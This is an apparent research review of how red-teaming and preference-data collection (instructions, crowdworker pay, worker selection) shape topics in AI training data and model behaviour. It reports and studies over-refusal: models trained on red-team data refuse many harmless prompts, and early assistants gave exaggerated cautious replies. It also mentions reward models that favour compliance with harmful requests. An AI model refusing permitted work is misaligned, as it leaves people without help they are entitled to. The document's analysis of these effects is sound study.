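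When a red-teaming task is open-ended, the topics covered depend on participants' habits, and a low count of attacks on one topic is hard to interpret without the instructions. If an exercise like this produces no attacks involving fraud, the system may be safe, or nobody may have thought of fraud. Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should publish red-team instructions with the results, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions.

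### Recent public exercises

Most of the recent public exercises assigned a subject. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. The first, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), enrolled 457 people and gave them three scenarios: harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes by a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. Hardly anyone told to make an AI "behave badly" would think of film spoilers, so assigning subjects can elicit topics that an open instruction almost never would.

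The organisers chose the red-teamers for the second exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the first. They assigned these red-teamers six categories of risk from a published list and asked them how useful the list was for red-teaming. The question gave participants a way to point out gaps in the list, which STAR's random assignment did not do. Kennedy and colleagues describe the exercises' designs but don't compare the range of harms that each produced.

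The third was in Singapore. According to the Infocomm Media Development Authority's page *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, experts from nine Asian countries tested four models for harmful stereotypes about groups in their own countries and collected more than 1,000 successful prompts. More than 300 people then took part online, trying to elicit the same kinds of stereotypes. Everyone was assigned the same subject, but the groups and languages varied with the participants, so local knowledge could still shape the prompts.

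The organisers later changed the topic from stereotypes to data leaks. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested AI applications for leaks of data. A comparison of prompts from the two editions would show this shift, but it would reflect the organisers' decision and not a change in what people in Asia worry about.

None of these exercises let some participants choose freely while assigning targets to others on the same system. DeepMind's 2022 Sparrow study, which compared specific rules with a general one, is still the closest thing to a direct test. Until somebody runs a larger test, the best split between open and assigned conversations is a matter of judgement.

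A developer could reasonably begin with a small open round, add any new harms to the list, and then assign targets from the longer list. STAR already combined assignment and open choice to some extent, because the program assigned the rule and participants chose the topic. How much an open round adds depends on who takes part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's make-up and instructions can both significantly influence which risks it covers.

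## Pay, selection of workers and platform rules

Two people with the same instructions may write about different things if a developer pays one by the conversation and the other by the hour. Anthropic used both schemes in its 2022 project. Its two papers describe the pay and recruitment in some detail but don't compare the topics the two groups wrote about, so readers have to infer any effect from the workers' incentives and from experiments on other kinds of work.

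### Pay by the conversation and by the hour

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 307 of their 324 red-teamers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's labour platform, and the other 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15 to $19, when California's minimum wage was $15. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

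Mechanical Turk workers earned $8.50 a set, or $1.70 per conversation. That comes to $17 an hour at six minutes per conversation and $34 an hour at three minutes, while workers paid by the hour earned $20 regardless of speed. Mechanical Turk workers therefore had a good reason to keep conversations short and pick subjects that needed little thought.

Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, but Mechanical Turk workers wrote faster, took on more tasks and supplied about 80% of the data. When Anthropic introduced a slower model, workers pointed out that each task took longer, and the company raised the pay rate. At the old rate, workers would have had a reason to avoid that model or cut their conversations short.

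Some red-teamers used the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y" to mass-produce insults. Twenty groups of people and 26 letters would give 520 prompts. Ganguli and colleagues blame the pay scheme. Anthropic had asked for creativity, so the incentive apparently influenced these workers more than the instructions did.

Topics that workers can finish quickly distort a count of prompts more than they distort training, because longer conversations produce more comparisons. Ganguli and colleagues asked for four exchanges per conversation but did not enforce this, and most conversations had between one and four. A single request for an insult therefore produced a quarter as many comparisons as a four-exchange conversation about robbing a bank.

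The public red-team data marks which workers came from Upwork, so outsiders could test whether pay affected the topics. There were only 17 Upwork workers, so it would be hard to separate the effect of hourly pay from a few people's habits, but a large difference in the use of templates should be visible.

### How few people wrote most of the data

About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 red-team attacks, or some 620 each. The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30.

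A standard way to express this concentration is the effective number of contributors. If $s_i$ is the share of the data that worker $i$ wrote, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

This measure equals the number of workers when everyone writes the same amount. For the red-team data it is at most about 77, and lower if the busiest 50 workers also wrote very different amounts.

The number of workers matters because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. Suppose a subject makes up 10% of the attacks, and we want to estimate its share in attacks from a new group of similar workers. If all 38,961 attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. If every worker stuck to a single subject, it would be about 7 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between, since workers typically covered five subjects in a set but some also mass-produced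 near-copies. Small differences between topics in this data are therefore less reliable than they would be if the attacks were independent.

The work was more concentrated early in the project, when roughly 20 workers had written about 80% of Anthropic's data, so the effective number of workers was at most 31.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) shows that this kind of concentration can affect models. It examined datasets for testing language understanding and found that workers' writing often revealed who they were. In two of three recent datasets, models did worse on examples by workers who had written none of the training data. The paper suggests that the problem is worst when a few people write the vast majority of examples. It recommends that training and test examples come from different workers.

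It would also be useful to split preference data by worker, so that nobody's comparisons appear in both the training and test sets. If a developer trains and tests a reward model on comparisons from the same 20 people, the test will partly measure how well the model has learned their favourite subjects and ways of asking. Anthropic's public red-team data identifies each worker by an anonymous number, so researchers can split it this way or recount the topics with every worker weighted equally.

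### How Anthropic chose its workers

Anthropic first invited American workers with Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record. Bai and colleagues had also tried the platform's general and international workers. Their spot-checks suggested these workers' data was of considerably lower quality, though they didn't study this systematically. Restricting the work to Americans probably made topics specific to other countries rarer.

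The researchers then spot-checked for sophisticated and varied writing only among the roughly 20 people who had written the most. People who wrote slowly or had little spare time therefore had almost no chance of being selected on Mechanical Turk, however interesting their prompts were. The researchers later vetted Upwork workers in a similarly light way.

Bai and colleagues chose workers who wrote well and had interesting discussions, guessing that they would also be better at picking the more helpful answer. This can unintentionally change the topics, because a discussion of a novel can look sophisticated, while a request to convert ounces to grams hardly can. Suppose that 8 of 20 workers mostly ask quick practical questions and 12 mostly discuss books and ideas. If the developer keeps 3 of the first group and 10 of the second, and everyone writes the same amount, the practical group's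 share of the data drops from 40% to 23% even though the instructions haven't changed.

The rule against repetition has a similar effect. Anthropic's helpfulness data contains nearly 30,000 conversations, at four comparisons each. If the 30 or so select workers wrote half of them, each would have written almost 500. Few people have 500 different things they want help with. Ordinary users keep asking for help with the same few things, such as emails or homework, but a worker who must avoid repetition has to look for new subjects. Unusual subjects will therefore make up a larger share of the data than of real use.

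Selecting workers by how often others agree with their choices would also have changed the topics. Researchers usually label a small set of examples themselves and check workers' labels against it. Bai and colleagues didn't select workers this way, and later found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. They did have workers review each other's conversations. People who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because sophisticated conversations made it harder to choose between the answers. Dropping everyone with a low score would have removed some of the difficult topics along with the careless workers.

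### Who Anthropic's workers were

Anthropic surveyed both the select workers and the larger Mechanical Turk group.

| | Larger group (115 answers) | Select workers (28 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 25% | 46% |
| White | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 9% | 4% |
| Asian | 3% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 4% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

Each person in the select group accounts for almost four percentage points, so most of the differences between the columns could be chance. Both groups differ more clearly from the US population. Ganguli and colleagues cite a census figure of 32.9% for Americans with a college degree, about half the share in either group. Only one of the 115 people in the larger group chose "Hispanic", compared with nearly a fifth of Americans, though some Hispanic respondents may have ticked "White".

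Nobody in the larger group was under 25, and only two of the select workers were. Schoolwork may therefore come up less often in the data than in chatbot users' conversations, since many of those users are students. PRISM found that older and younger people raise somewhat different topics, which makes this gap plausible.

These figures describe the red-teamers, not the prompts they wrote. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't link anyone's background to their prompts. Only 115 of the 324 red-teamers answered, and Anthropic can't tell how many of the 50 most prolific were among them. If most of those 50 were men, for example, men could have written most of the attacks even though the survey shows slightly more women than men.

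### Experiments on pay

The best-known experiments on crowdworkers' pay show how pay affects the amount and quality of work and, in one case, the variety of wording. They mostly used tasks with right answers and did not measure topics.

In 2009, Mason and Watts found that higher pay per task led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. According to the Penn Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, Watts paid people at one of three rates to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Mason and Watts thought that better-paid workers came to see their work as worth more, and so felt no extra reason to try harder. If that holds for writing prompts, a higher rate per conversation would bring in more conversations without making them more thoughtful. It might also concentrate the data further among a few workers, if the extra conversations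 came mainly from people who already wrote a lot.

The basis of payment seems to matter more. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to look for planets in graphs of a star's brightness, which dips when a planet passes in front of the star. They randomly assigned 356 people to one of three payment schemes and set the rates so hourly earnings would be similar.

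| Payment for each | Seconds per graph | Graphs per session | Dips marked per graph | Marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip marked (2.0 cents) | 28 | 39 | 1.90 | 64% |
| Graph (3.3 cents) | 21 | 61 | 1.38 | 66% |
| Minute (8.0 cents) | 35 | 46 | 1.35 | 71% |

Mao and colleagues found that workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph, and were more accurate. This fits Anthropic's experience with Upwork and Mechanical Turk, and it is stronger evidence because the researchers recruited everyone from one platform and assigned the pay schemes at random.

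People paid per dip marked about 40% more dips in the same kind of graph. How they were paid affected what they reported seeing, not only how fast they worked. Paying red-teamers for each successful attack might have a similar effect, because workers would have a reason to return to subjects where the model was weak and to count borderline replies as successes.

Paying more can improve quality in some tasks. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, had 1,000 people proofread articles with 20 planted spelling mistakes for a base payment of 50 cents. Workers who learned they would get an extra dollar found 1.3 more mistakes on average. The gain was the same whether the dollar was unconditional or depended on finding 75% of the mistakes other workers had found.

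Ho and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier results to workers' beliefs about what they had to do to get paid. Their proofreaders didn't know how many mistakes they had to find, so a larger payment gave them more reason to find extra ones to be safe. In earlier studies, the task was easy or the instructions made the standard clearer. Ho and colleagues also found that bonuses work only if they are large enough and extra effort improves the result. Thinking of a fresh subject for a prompt takes effort, so a bonus might produce more varied topics, provided workers knew the developer would check for variety.

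The one experiment on variety, a paraphrase study by Jiang and colleagues, found no such benefit. The score for difference in wording was 69 out of 100 with a bonus for novelty and 66 without one. However, about 99% of the correct sentences were distinct with or without the bonus, which left it almost nothing to improve. People who write prompts for a chatbot repeat subjects much more easily than whole sentences, which leaves more room for a bonus to increase variety.

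Some bonuses would harm preference data. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. This is useful for questions with a right answer. But workers comparing chatbot answers under the same scheme would have a reason to pick the one they expected most people to like, and the data would hide real disagreement.

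### Approval, confidentiality and privacy

Workers on Mechanical Turk also have to protect their approval rating, the share of their past work that companies have accepted. As Ho and colleagues described the system in 2015, the company that posts a task can reject the finished work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their rating. Companies can exclude workers with low ratings from later tasks.

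Fear of rejection changes how people work. Ho and colleagues promised some proofreaders that they would be paid if they found at least one mistake. When no bonus was offered, this group found 1.5 fewer mistakes than proofreaders without that promise. In the planet experiment, many workers stopped early because they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some told Mao and colleagues that they did only a little work for an unfamiliar company until they knew whether it would be accepted.

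In a writing task, workers who worry about rejection may copy the examples on the task page more closely and avoid odd or controversial subjects, because prompts that resemble the examples are the least likely to be rejected. None of these experiments tested this. Any such effect would probably be strongest among newcomers, because Anthropic's select workers were in daily contact with the company and could ask what was acceptable. A promise to accept everything might lead workers to try more unusual subjects, but the proofreading result suggests that some would also put in less effort.

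Secrecy rules can affect how much workers influence each other. Anthropic's red-team page told workers that the project was confidential and asked them not to share details. Without such a rule, workers discuss tasks with each other. During a pilot of the planet experiment, Mao and colleagues found people comparing their earnings on a Mechanical Turk forum, and the well-paid task attracted a large number of workers. The discussion mostly stopped after the researchers asked people not to talk about the task. On a writing task, a forum could spread a convenient template as easily as news about pay. Anthropic's Slack channel, where staff discussed difficult cases with the select workers, may have spread ideas in the same way.

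Privacy rules may discourage workers from raising personal subjects. Ganguli and colleagues warned red-teamers not to include information that could identify them, and told them that Anthropic might publish the conversations without names. These measures protected the workers and would matter little to someone trying to make the model insult them. In a task that asks people to seek help, though, the same warnings could discourage them from describing their own illness, debts or marriage. This may be one reason personal advice seems scarce in commissioned data.

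The freedom to skip upsetting material also depends partly on pay. Specialists in online safety advised Anthropic to pay workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of harmful content. Ganguli and colleagues followed this advice for the Upwork workers who later reviewed the attacks. These reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it without losing money. They reported little distress, averaging 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4 for feeling upset, although only 15 people answered the survey. The red-teamers on Mechanical Turk could also avoid any subject, but they earned nothing for time spent taking a break or looking for a less unpleasant idea.

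Skipping may also have slightly distorted the topic counts, because the reviewers assigned the tags that show which harms were common in the red-team data. If they skipped the most disturbing conversations, subjects such as child abuse would be under-counted in the tags as well as under-represented in the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how often anyone skipped.

### When workers use a chatbot to write

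Anthropic finished collecting its red-team attacks in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few workers probably had an AI model write their prompts. Workers today can paste a task page into a chatbot and ask for 50 ideas. Payment by the task makes this tempting for the same reason it made templates tempting.

The effect on topics would depend on how workers used the chatbot. They would still be choosing their own topics if they asked it to correct their English. But if they asked it for ideas, many could end up with similar lists, because they would be using the same few models. The developer would then get much less variety than it would expect from hundreds of workers. This should be less common in red-team tasks than in ordinary ones, because some models refuse harmful requests.

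Anthropic's way of choosing workers would also be riskier now. Spot-checks for sophisticated and varied writing made sense when good writing took effort. Chatbots now write fluently on many subjects, so the same checks could favour the workers who used them most. Hourly pay would weaken the incentive to use a chatbot. A developer could also ask workers to base prompts on something they had recently needed help with, which is harder to delegate to a chatbot.

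### Professional workforces

Crowdworkers on open platforms are no longer the main source of preference data for leading models. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, usually through specialised vendors. Lambert describes the deals with these vendors from experience, since the contracts are rarely public.

In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers data weekly for six weeks. The buyer and vendor adjust the task in the first weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early data because of quality problems. If the early instructions produced different topics from the later ones, discarding the early batches would remove some of the early topics from the final dataset, and a reader with only one version of the instructions could not tell.

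Buyers also have to reserve workers for high-demand subjects, such as mathematics and coding, weeks in advance. The share of coding in such a dataset depends much more on what the buyer ordered and what the vendor could staff than on what workers wanted to ask. Workers can still influence the topics within an order, because someone who has to write 100 coding prompts chooses which programs to ask about.

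Instructions may have less effect on which answer workers choose. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional workers told to apply a set of preferences do so or fall back on their own values. It is also unclear whether labelling the same kind of answer for months changes what a person prefers. Outsiders have little chance of finding out, because vendors' standard terms often forbid the buyer to release the data. A developer who wants to publish its prompts and comparisons has to negotiate permission before signing.

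## What the collected topics do to trained models

A model trained on preference data can learn to associate a topic with a type of answer. If most prompts mentioning Muslims come from people trying to provoke the assistant, and the preferred answer is usually a refusal, the model may also refuse harmless questions about Muslims. Researchers call this over-refusal, and the audit of Anthropic's 2022 dataset included a training experiment to test whether the data causes it.

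### The audit's training experiment

Chehbouni and colleagues used three small language models: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose old models on purpose, because these had not gone through extensive safety training and any new refusals would probably come from Anthropic's data. They trained each model on three versions of the dataset:

- the helpfulness half alone (118,263 comparisons)
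- the full data (160,800)
- the full data without any example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms (154,076)

Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method needs no separate reward model, because it adjusts the assistant itself on the comparisons. Write $\pi$ for the probability that the assistant gives an answer and $\pi_0$ for the same probability in a frozen copy from before this stage. The loss is

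$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_0(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_0(y_r|x)}\right]\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss, except that an answer's score is now how much more likely the assistant is to give it than the frozen copy is. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the assistant can drift from that copy. Because this loss trains the assistant itself, a topic's share of the comparisons affects the assistant directly.

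Chehbouni and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the Terminator films, contain alarming words. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The last column below is the difference between the two refusal rates, in percentage points.

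| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness half | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | Without identity terms | 23.18% | 49.18% | 26.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness half | 0.08% | 1.40% | 1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% | 28.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17.17% | 39.34% | 22.2 |
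| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness half | 0.13% | 0.98% | 0.9 |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% | 36.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21.41% | 59.30% | 37.9 |

Models trained on the helpfulness half refused almost nothing. Adding the red-team half made all three models refuse many unsafe prompts, but also between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Removing the identity terms lowered the refusal rate on safe prompts by 10.6 percentage points in GPT-2 Large and 4.5 in OPT, but raised it by 1.2 in Pythia.

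The researchers then took 25 safe questions about absurd forms of discrimination and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full data, refused 92% of the questions about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The questions were otherwise the same, so the terms must account for these gaps.

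### Whether the imbalance in identity terms caused the refusals

The gaps between groups don't show which training data led GPT-2 Large to treat the terms differently. It had already been trained on a lot of web text, in which some groups' names may appear near hostile language more often than others. Training on red-team data could then have taught it to refuse anything that resembled hostile text, even if Anthropic's data had mentioned every group equally often.

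The filtered dataset was meant to settle this. The model trained on it refused less for almost every term, but it also refused fewer unsafe prompts. The difference between refusals of unsafe and safe prompts hardly changed in GPT-2 Large and OPT, and it shrank in Pythia. Filtering apparently made the models less likely to refuse in general, but no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

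Reducing the amount of red-team data could have had the same effect. If most of the removed examples came from the red-team half, that half shrank noticeably. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of examples from each half, but only examples without identity terms. Repeating it with several random selections would also show how much refusal rates vary by chance. With only one model for each combination of starting model and dataset, the small changes in OPT and Pythia could be due to chance.

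Another problem with counting phrases is that the program treated confusion as refusal. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data responded with an apology for not understanding and a request to rephrase the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 Large trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness half. Many of the preferred answers in the red-team half failed to respond properly, so the models were partly imitating the failures of Anthropic's early chatbot. Training on the same prompts with better answers might have produced fewer apologies.

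The program may also have missed refusals. When asked how to liquidate a group of people, GPT-2 Large trained on the filtered data output advice to resolve the situation amicably, with no apology in the reply. If filtering changed how the model worded its refusals, the program could have recorded a drop in refusals that hadn't happened.

Removing the identity terms may also have made GPT-2 Large less safe. Chehbouni and colleagues gave the models toxic sentence openings and checked whether at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For GPT-2 Large, this happened with 54% of openings after training on the helpfulness half, 16% after the full data and 24% after the filtered data. For OPT and Pythia, they found no significant difference between the full and filtered data.

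The experiment is therefore good evidence that the red-team half causes over-refusal in small models, and that how much they over-refuse depends on which group a prompt mentions. The evidence that the uneven spread of identity terms causes this is much weaker.

### Why the two halves conflict

Anthropic had already found in 2022 that its helpfulness data and red-team data conflicted. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness data to all red-team data in steps of 10%. The models trained on only one type of data did much worse than chance on the other.

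A reward model does worse than chance when it follows a rule that is usually wrong. On the helpfulness task, workers tended to prefer the answer that did more of what they had asked. On the red-team task, the preferred answer for training was the less harmful one, which often did less of what the worker had asked. If choosing the answer that does more of what was asked were right for 70% of helpfulness comparisons but only 30% of red-team comparisons, a reward model that learned this rule from the helpfulness data would do worse than chance on the red-team data.

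Reward models trained on both halves did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may first classify the conversation and then apply the matching rule. Topic would be an obvious clue, since recipes are common in one half and slurs and crimes in the other. A harmless question that shares words with the red-team prompts could then lead the model to apply the wrong rule, which would explain the audit's results even if identity terms play no special role.

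People would rarely make this mistake, because they have a sense of which reasons for a choice are plausible. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. We would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first in the alphabet. A standard preference model, however, treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason. Similarly, people can see that an answer was bad because it insulted a religious group, not because it mentioned one.

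The conflict is probably smaller in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave the red-team comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The largest model in the audit had 2.8 billion parameters, so the audit's refusal rates may be higher than the same data would produce in a larger model.

Bai and colleagues also combined their data with comparisons of summaries, and accuracy did not fall on either. Mixing different kinds of data therefore seems harmless in itself, but it causes conflict when the data rewards opposite behaviour on different topics.

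### What choosing the worse answer did to the assistant

The instruction to choose the more harmful answer caused a further problem when Anthropic trained the assistant. Early versions gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues think these versions had learned too much about avoiding harm and too little about being helpful. Refusing is easy to learn because "I can't answer that" gets a good score on almost any red-team prompt, whereas a helpful answer must be different each time. The assistant's scores on red-team prompts had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range.

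The researchers would have preferred an assistant that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". The data contained few examples of this because each conversation continued from the worse answer, so sophisticated responses to harmful requests were rare after the first exchange. As a result, the data mainly taught the models which responses to avoid.

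DPO has the same limitation. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains that the method does not explicitly train a model towards good answers that are missing from the comparisons. The auditors found few acceptable answers even among the preferred ones in the red-team half, so their small models had few good refusals to learn from.

Anthropic partly made up for a flaw in its instruction about choosing answers by training the assistant on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which changed the mix of topics. Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best answer in future. But in early trials, some workers were confused about having to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful answer, and they often made mistakes, so a new version would need clearer instructions.

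### Preferences that differ between datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets, which can also conflict. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues compared seven such datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. For each dataset, a program learned up to 32 ways that pairs of answers tend to differ, such as one refusing and the other complying. A language model described each difference in words. The researchers then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being chosen, after accounting for length.

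| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
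| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Anthropic's data has two entries because its halves conflict. Complying with the request counts against an answer in the red-team half, while evading it counts against an answer in the other. Datasets also conflict with each other. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. A developer who combines LMArena with Anthropic's red-team data will train a model on both a strong dislike of refusals and a preference for them.

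Topics are only one possible reason for such differences. LMArena voters' dislike of refusals appears in the data partly because some people asked for sexual or illegal content. But those voters also chose for themselves, whereas Anthropic told its workers which answer to pick. The answers people chose between matter too. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same invitation to talk about values, but PRISM's 21 models differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question at all, while Community Alignment's deliberately varied answers differed more in content.

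The sustainability result shows how the choice of prompts could teach a model something nobody intended. Three quarters of Community Alignment's contributors placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what people had asked. A reward model could learn to penalise it everywhere, including when someone asks how to save energy. Including more prompts about the environment could help the model learn when the subject is welcome.

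The differences the analysis found explain only about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model can predict. They may not have caused people's choices, but a model can learn a misleading pattern either way.

Movva and colleagues also tested how much voters' choices matter when the prompts stay the same. They trained a reward model on LMArena votes and gave it a safety test where guessing would score 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it was clearly rating unsafe answers higher. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 comparisons that most clearly rewarded compliance with harmful requests raised the score to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other abilities. The topics were the same both times, so the safety of a trained model can't be predicted from a list of topics alone.

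### Adding harmless prompts that look harmful

Several experiments from 2026 do the opposite and vary the prompts. Most fine-tune a model on both harmful and harmless prompts and measure how often it refuses each kind. They generally use example answers instead of human comparisons, so they test the effect of the prompts but not of workers' choices.

Training on harmful prompts alone produces severe over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), this training led two models to refuse more than 78% of harmless prompts written in the style of an attack, such as a role play with an innocent request. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts in that style lowered the rate to between 30% and 66% but made the models slightly less safe. The mixed datasets were twice as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a drop.

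The topic and wording of harmless training prompts seem to matter much more than their number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the innocent parts of harmful prompts, had a model write harmless requests around them, and trained on 248 of these requests. This reduced over-refusal much more than training on about 22,000 general-purpose examples did. The result is some of the strongest evidence that a model can learn to refuse a topic, and that harmless prompts about other topics do little to correct the refusals.

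*Safety for Whom?* (2026) took a similar approach, using a model to rewrite each harmful training prompt twice, once as another harmful request and once as a harmless request on a neighbouring topic. Training on these pairs mainly reduced false refusals on new pairs of the same kind. Training on a separate set of harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording reduced false refusals on other prompts that only looked dangerous.

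Anthropic had a similar aim when it suggested, in a Slack message to its select workers, that they ask for help with things that only seemed bad. A developer could go further and ask red-teamers to follow every attack with a harmless question on the same subject. The attacks and harmless questions would then share topics, so a reward model could not tell them apart by topic.

Nobody has found a ratio of harmful to harmless prompts that works in every case. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used a fixed set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and got the best results with two to three times as many harmful prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) found the best balance with 1,200 of each. Both experiments changed the total amount of data along with the ratio. Their prompts also differed, so the right ratio may depend on how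 closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

More safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) added different amounts of safety data to the training of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. With examples from BeaverTails, which reuses Anthropic's red-team prompts, safety got worse as the share of safe examples rose. *DataRx* suggests that these examples were noisy. It suggests that in some other cases where extra data hurt, the examples covered too few kinds of risk. If so, gaps in what red-teamers write about can weaken a model's defences as well as leave them incomplete.

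### Changing the mix of ordinary topics

Outside safety, the effects of changing the mix of prompts are less predictable. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports several tests. One started with a general mix of 100,000 examples and added one kind of data at a time, at the stage where a model imitates example answers, before any training on preferences. Higher scores are better.

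| Added data | Coding | Maths | Following precise instructions | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 6.6 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
| Code | 26.8 | 6.9 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| Maths | 18.3 | 14.2 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Safety | 14.0 | 6.5 | 56.0 | 6.8 |
| WildChat | 23.2 | 6.9 | 59.7 | 19.2 |

Adding maths data more than doubled the maths score but lowered the scores for coding and following precise instructions. Safety data also lowered the coding score. The prompts and answers changed together, so the answers could explain some of these effects. For example, the WildChat gain may partly reflect the style of its answers. Differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

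At the preference stage, the developers fixed the total at 100,000 examples and varied the mix of prompts. More coding prompts lowered the coding scores. Giving a topic a larger share of the data therefore doesn't always make the model better at it, and developers can't work out the best mix from the shares alone.

Prompts also differ in how much a model can learn from them. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), the same reward model picked the best and worst answers to every prompt. Assistants did better when trained on prompts whose possible answers varied widely in how strongly the reward model preferred them. Selecting prompts by this variation rather than by topic could still change the mix of topics, because answers vary more on some subjects than on others. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found a strong correlation between the quality of prompts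 and the quality of answers in public datasets, so a worker who hurries through a writing task may lower the quality of both.

Some behaviour hardly depends on any one topic. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether a model can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into its internal activity. The study trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with DPO, first leaving out one kind of prompt at a time and then using each kind alone. The detection score was 14.4 with all the data and between 8.3 and 14.2 with one kind missing. Safety prompts alone gave 3.8. The study concludes that no single kind was necessary or sufficient, although multilingual prompts alone gave 14.9, as good as the full mix. A general ability like this can come from many mixes of topics, whereas over-refusal seems to depend on whether particular topics appear in both harmful and harmless prompts.

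### What applies to current models

Instructions to crowdworkers now explain much less of the topic mix in some models' preference data. *Olmo 3* lists the sources of all 259,922 prompts in the preference data for its larger chat dataset. Only 493 came from OpenAssistant's volunteers and 30,248 from WildChat's users. Coding sets supplied 16%, maths sets 10% and safety sets 10%, and many of the prompts were synthetic. For many pairs of answers, the developers treated the one from a large model as better than the one from a small model, and an AI judge compared others, so people did not choose between the answers.

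Olmo's developers chose the mix of preference data mainly by training on several mixes and comparing test results. They cite OpenAI's finding that people mostly ask chatbots for advice and information, and designed the chat model for those uses. But coding's share of Olmo's preference data was about four times its share of consumer ChatGPT messages. The list of benchmarks would explain the topics in this dataset better than any instructions to workers.

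Using user logs also requires decisions about topics. When the developers prepared prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, they found a lot of role play in WildChat. One character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 prompts. They limited each character to ten appearances, so the final mix reflects their judgment of what was too much as well as what users wanted.

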